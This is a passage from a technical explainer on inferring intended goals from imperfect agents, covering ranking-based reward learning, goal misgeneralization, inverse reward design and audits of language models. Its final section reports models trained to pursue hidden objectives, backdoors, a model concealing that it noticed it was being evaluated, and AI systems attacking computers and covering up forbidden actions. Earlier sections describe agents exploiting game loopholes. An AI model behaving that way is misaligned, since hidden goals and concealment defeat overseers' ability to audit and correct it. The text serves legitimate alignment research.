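In step 2, if two attempts have total rewards J₁ and J₂, the network's probability that the second is better is exp(J₂)/(exp(J₁) + exp(J₂)). This is the formula for noisy choice with β = 1, but it describes the person who ranks the attempts instead of the agent that made them. Suppose three robots walk one, two and three metres, and the person ranks longer walks higher. A reward for distance explains the ranking, and it also implies that ten metres would be even better. Most earlier methods instead fitted a reward under which the attempts themselves seemed nearly optimal.

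The experiments closely resemble the problem of recovering an intended rule from a flawed learner. The attempts came from partly trained agents, and in the Atari games the researchers hid the score, which was the true reward, from the reward network. With 12 ranked attempts per game, T-REX scored higher than the best attempt in seven of eight games.

T-REX also worked with imperfect rankings. In one simulated robot task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When the researchers asked online workers to compare videos of the games, the majority judgments were right for 63–88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

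In the robot tasks, they also ranked attempts only by when each occurred in training, counting later ones as better. In most cases, the results were comparable to those with true rankings. An analyst who has saved copies of an agent from different stages of training could therefore rank its attempts without asking anyone. But if a bad habit grew stronger during training, the method would probably treat it as part of the goal.

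### Making a ranking by adding noise

An analyst may have only one finished agent. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), Brown, Goo and Niekum presented D-REX, which creates its own ranking:

1. Train a network to copy the demonstrator's action in each state.
2. Run the copy with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts as usual.
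3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy counted as best.
4. Learn a reward function from this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a new agent to maximize the learned reward.

The Atari experiments used ten attempts by a partly trained agent and 100 generated runs at five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. The table compares the score of the best attempt available to each method with the new agent's average score.

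| Task | Best attempt given to T-REX | T-REX | Best attempt given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

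D-REX also outperformed the best attempt in two simulated robot tasks, so it succeeded in eight of nine tasks overall. These scores somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers trained three agents per Atari game and reported the best one. An analyst who doesn't know the true reward could not tell which of the three to keep.

A high score doesn't prove that the method recovered the goal. In Q*bert, the reward that T-REX learned tracked the true score poorly, and the agent trained on it got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole in the same game. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games without a clear winner.

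The key assumption in D-REX is that noise makes the behaviour worse. Suppose each state has one right action out of n, and the copy takes it with probability q. With noise, the probability becomes

q(1 − ε) + ε/n

If a demonstrator picks the right one of four actions with probability q, and noise replaces its choice with a uniformly random action with probability ε, then ranking less noisy demonstrations higher works only when the demonstrator is better than chance. With q = 0.6, the share of right actions falls from 60% without noise to 42.5% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1, so the ranking is correct. With q = 0.1, the share rises from 10% to 17.5% and then to 25%, so the ranking is backwards. Brown and colleagues checked this assumption in their tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

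D-REX's assumption that noise makes behavior worse is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Suppose an agent picks A 73% of the time. Replacing half of its choices with random ones lowers that to about 62%, and replacing all of them lowers it to 50%. Because A becomes rarer as the noise increases, D-REX infers that A is good. It makes the same inference for the agent that wants B and chooses badly, because both agents produce identical data.

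The assumption also explains which mistakes D-REX can correct. Random slips stay about as common or become more common as noise increases, so D-REX doesn't reward them. But if the demonstrator always makes the same pointless detour, noise makes the detour rarer, and D-REX will tend to reward it as if it were part of the goal. T-REX instead uses a person's ranking of real attempts. If the person ranks them by their results, the detour gets no credit, provided that it is equally common in good and bad attempts. T-REX can therefore correct some systematic errors that D-REX would copy, but only because the ranking adds information from outside the agent.

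Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the new agent is certain to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible total must be greater than

e + 2δ/(1 − γ)

where δ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, γ is the discount on future reward, and e measures how far the new agent's behaviour is from optimal. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds up to 2 over the whole run. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor, so beating a poor demonstrator is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

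### Demonstrators of different quality

Recent work tries to relax these assumptions by using several demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a method that infers how skilled each demonstrator is from mixed data, without a ranking. The method does not assume that more noise always worsens performance, an assumption that may be false in complex tasks. For example, a random move might free a robot stuck in a corner. The paper also criticizes T-REX and D-REX for fixing the reward function before training the new agent. That agent may reach states that no demonstration covered, where the learned reward may be unreliable.

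*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies when imperfect demonstrations alone are enough to recover reward functions that make the intended behaviour optimal. It works with the set of all reward functions that remain possible instead of choosing one. Different demonstrators can narrow this set. Suppose one always picks A and another always picks B, and the analyst knows that neither choice is more than 1 worse than the best option. Then the rewards of A and B differ by at most 1, and no third option is more than 1 better than either. Earlier work had shown that imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set, but assumed that an optimal demonstrator was also available.

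Varying the environment can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review connecting the field to economists' models of choice, reports a 2022 proof that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can yield a reward function that works in new environments, even if the true reward remains partly unknown. It also warns that real demonstrations are noisy and that the analyst's list of relevant features always leaves out something the expert cared about.

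More demonstrators and environments help most when the mistakes vary. If every demonstrator has the same bias, their agreement looks like evidence of a shared goal. Agents trained the same way are likely to share biases, so an analyst comparing several agents should include some trained differently, or get a few trusted judgments about which outcomes are better.

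## Trained agents whose learned goal differs from the intended one

Training can give an agent a different goal from the one its trainers intended, so an analyst who filters out every random slip in its behaviour may still recover a goal they never had in mind. The learned goal is the reward function that best explains what the agent does, in new situations as well as familiar ones. The intended goal is f*, as before. An analyst needs the learned goal to predict the agent, but needs the intended goal to repair or replace it, because a new agent trained on even a perfect account of the learned goal would make the same mistake more efficiently.

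### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still dodging enemies on the way.

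In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent instead dies or gets stuck, that is a capability failure.

An agent can often reach the coin without having learned to seek it, so its score can be misleading. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent reached the coin in about 59% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right reached it in about 56%, because the coin was often in its way. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

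Collecting more behaviour doesn't average out this error. Suppose an analyst uses a noisy-choice model in which an agent heads for the wrong place 10% of the time. Each level in which the agent passes the coin and reaches the end multiplies the odds in favour of "go to the end" by 9, so ten such levels make the odds about 3.5 billion to one. Studying more agents wouldn't help either, because Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in training runs with different random seeds. Ranking noisy runs, as D-REX does, would also fail, because random actions make the agent reach the end less often. All of this evidence correctly identifies the learned goal, so the analyst becomes more certain of the wrong f*.

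A little variety in training can prevent the error. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the test levels. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of its training reward, so a small difference in reward was enough to separate the two goals. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the last 20% of each level, and its agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. More variety was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner. The agents relied on the cheese's usual location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

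### Stating the learned goal

"Go to the end" is only a hypothesis about what the agent learned. It might have learned to move right, or to head for the tall wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" is the better description.

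The agent consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. An analyst who read the agent's goal from the critic, a natural place to look for it, would have found a goal that the trainers did not intend and the agent did not follow.

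Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other tasks.

| Rewarded in training | New situation | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese in the upper right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner |
| Reaching a yellow line in a maze | A maze with a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Opening chests with keys, with two chests for every key | Two keys for every chest | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

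The yellow gem example shows why an agent's behaviour can't establish what its trainers intended. An agent that prefers yellow things to lines has made a mistake only if the trainers cared about the shape, and the training examples don't show whether they did, because every line was also yellow. In the keys example, the reward function did distinguish the goals, since collecting keys never earned a reward. But keys were scarce in training, and collecting them usually helped the agent open more chests.

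The researchers also proposed a test for whether an agent that scores badly is pursuing a goal. It compares the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. On a small grid, a policy that went to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking. A policy that had memorized one route, and got lost when it started somewhere else, had a probability of 0.07. A policy that always found the real goal also got 0.9999. The test can therefore distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that lacks skill, but not from one with the right goal.

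### The cheese inside the maze network

An agent that doesn't reliably pursue the intended goal may still contain that goal somewhere inside it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. The researchers tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

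The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so the agent seems to respond to cheese that looks close even when the walls make the route long.

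A faithful description of this agent would be something like "go to the cheese if it is near, and otherwise go to the corner". To recover f*, the analyst has to discard half of that rule but can't tell from the behaviour which half is the mistake.

Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values appeared at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the 11 grids with the same grids from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

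The researchers could also redirect the agent without further training by setting one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer to 5.5. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. On small mazes, the average probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647. Editing all 11 grids raised it to 0.695. Moving the real cheese to the square worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. None of these methods could send the agent to every part of the maze, and squares far from its usual route to the corner were the hardest targets.

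So the network contained a usable representation of the intended goal, which its behaviour alone would have shown less clearly. But Mini and colleagues already knew that the cheese was the goal, and they picked out the 11 grids by eye because those grids followed the cheese. A maze-solving network also has to represent walls and its own position, and this one had some tendency to head for the corner. Nothing in the activations marks the cheese as the intended goal and the corner as a side effect. Someone who didn't know the intended goal could have listed candidate goals from the network, but would have needed other evidence to choose between them.

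The training mazes probably also help explain the representation. The cheese moved around within its block, so an agent that could locate it would have finished sooner. In CoinRun, the coin was always in the same place relative to the wall, and the critic's estimates hardly depended on the coin. If an intended goal made no difference to the reward in training, the network may hardly represent it.

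### The stated reward as evidence of intent

Trainers often leave a written reward function, which is some of the best evidence of what they wanted, but it can also be wrong. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misgeneralized goal from a badly specified reward by the agent's score on the written reward. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly, while an agent with a badly specified reward scores well but still does something unwanted.

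*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the stated reward as an observation about the intended one instead of a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, and makes the function favour dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, so her function assigns it an arbitrary value.

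The method assumes that Alice chose a reward function that works well in the environment she had in mind:

P(r | r\*, M) ∝ exp(β · V(r; r\*, M))

Here r is the reward function she wrote, r\* is the one she really wants, and M is the training environment. V is the average amount of r\* that a robot earns in M when it acts on r. This is the noisy-choice model again, applied to the designer instead of the agent, and β sets how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns it around:

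P(r\* | r, M) ∝ P(r\*) · exp(β · V(r; r\*, M)) / Z(r\*)

Z(r\*) is the sum of exp(β · V) over all the reward functions she could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave a high reward to everything would always be rated the most likely.

A small example shows what the formula can and can't recover. Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over five squares of dirt and the other over three squares of grass. Each dirt square carries a penalty of 1. Alice sets the penalty for each grass square at 3, so the robot takes the dirt route. The analyst considers two possible true penalties for grass (1 or 3) and two for lava (1 or 10), treats all four combinations as equally likely at first, and sets β = 1.

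If grass really costs 3, the dirt route costs 5 and the grass route costs 9. Alice would then write 3 rather than 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. If grass really costs 1, the grass route costs only 3, and she would write 3 with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. The formula gives these results:

| True cost of grass | True cost of lava | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
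| 3 | 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 10 | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 25% | 5% |

The probability that grass costs 3 has risen to about 89%. The probability that lava costs 10 is still 50%, because the training map has no lava, so Alice's choice could not depend on lava's cost.

Now the robot faces a new map, where it can take a shortcut over two squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over five squares of dirt. If Alice's reward function happens to treat lava like dirt, a robot that takes it literally calculates a penalty of 3 for the shortcut and 5 for the detour, so it crosses the lava. A robot that uses the inferred probabilities expects a penalty of either 3 or 12 for the shortcut, which averages 7.5, so it takes the detour.

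Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot more cautious by having it plan for the worst case among a sample of likely reward functions. In their simulations, where lava covered 5% of the test maps, it drove into lava much less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. This worked even when neither the designer nor the robot had a category for lava and the robot received only 50 raw sensor readings per square. It worked less well when the stated reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. A drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

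The method therefore recovers the parts of the intended goal that the training environment tested, and it shows which parts are still unknown. Testing more environments recovers those parts too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses a version of the formula that sums V over several environments, and an assistant proposes new environments to the designer. If the assistant showed Alice the map with the lava shortcut and she responded by setting a penalty of 10 for lava, the same calculation would raise the probability that the intended penalty is 10 from 50% to 89%.

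Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat two reward functions as equally likely if they lead to similar behaviour in training, whichever one the designer wrote. In CoinRun, their method would therefore rate "reward the coin" and "reward the end of the level" as equally likely, even though the designer wrote "coin". This caution makes sense in the lava example, because Alice had overlooked lava. But a designer who wrote "coin" when "end of the level" would have worked just as well was probably thinking of coins, and an analyst should give that some weight.

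The inference also depends on the assumed model of the designer's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model with more or less random errors, and left systematic errors to future work. They also considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the intended goal may not be one of these.

### Keeping several goals and asking a person

When two goals fit the training data equally well, the analyst can keep both and ask someone who knows which one was intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) does this for classifiers with a two-stage method called DivDis. The first stage trains one network with several outputs that must each fit the labelled examples. On new, unlabelled examples, a penalty discourages the outputs from giving answers that predict one another. The second stage uses a few labels for the new examples to pick the best output.

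Suppose every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One output might learn to recognize the animal and another the background. A single labelled picture of a cow on sand would show which was intended. The paper reports much better performance than earlier methods on data that fit several rules. The selected output can match the intended rule, but only if the new data include cases where the rules disagree and a person has labelled them.

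Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the end, and record which situations earned a reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, and save images from the first 50 time steps of each without recording any rewards.
3. Look for different reward functions that fit the training record. ACE found two, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin.
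4. Show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and ask which is right.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on the chosen reward function.

They also trained a "prudent" agent that skipped the question and maximized the average of both candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
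| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The chosen reward function was the intended one, so here the method recovered f* and not just the learned goal. The agent also turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. Averaging also helped, probably because an agent can often collect the coin and still reach the end. If the two goals had conflicted, a compromise might have achieved neither.

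The paper's subtitle is too strong in claiming a solution to goal misgeneralization, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those misses may be failures of skill, but the paper doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so readers can't tell how many. The algorithm is proprietary, and two of the paper's five authors, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, worked for a company called Aligned AI. The paper gives few details of how the algorithm generates candidate goals, which is the hard part because a person can choose the intended goal only if it is among them.

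### Auditing language models for hidden objectives

With language models, the developer's intentions are often easier to find than the model's actual goal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. It also says that a model's behaviour might not always match this description. An auditor with such a document doesn't need to infer the intended goal from the model, but does need to find out what the model learned and compare the two. As with Alice's robot, though, a written statement is most reliable for the kinds of situation its writers had in mind.

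Auditors practise on models whose goals the experimenters already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They kept this objective secret from four teams of auditors. Three teams discovered it, using the model's internal features, its behaviour and its training data. The fourth team, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, did not. The experimenters could check the teams' answers because they had deliberately trained this objective into the model, though a developer wouldn't want an assistant to have it.

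More recent tools can reduce the need for training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both are rewarded more when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. In an automated test, AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned and recover the goal it had learned. Agents with this tool did better than the alternatives, and they could succeed without seeing that model's training data.

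The training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model recognized that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. If a model acts differently when it detects a test, its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its goal elsewhere.

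An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what the training changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models with planted behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. However, it shows what fine-tuning did, which may not be what the trainer wanted. The same comparison on the CoinRun agent would presumably reveal a tendency to move right.

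Shone and Dunlap also studied models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, leaving much of it in the network. In the maze agent, the network's contents were closer to the intended goal than its behaviour was, but in these models the behaviour was closer. An analyst therefore can't assume that whatever lies deeper in a network is closer to f*.

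Reading a model's written reasoning is the simplest way to look for its goal, but it may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team at Anthropic now puts more effort into detecting misaligned behaviour from activations and tracing the causes of that behaviour, partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

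Lindsey's team also studies how models generalize, which affects what an auditor can infer from their behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent learned one wrong goal and followed it almost everywhere. A language model might instead follow the intended goal in situations like those its developers trained it on, and act on older habits in others. Averaging its behaviour over all situations would then mix the intended goal with those habits. An analyst who knows which situations the training covered can give more weight to the model's behaviour there, although even that behaviour may fit more than one goal.
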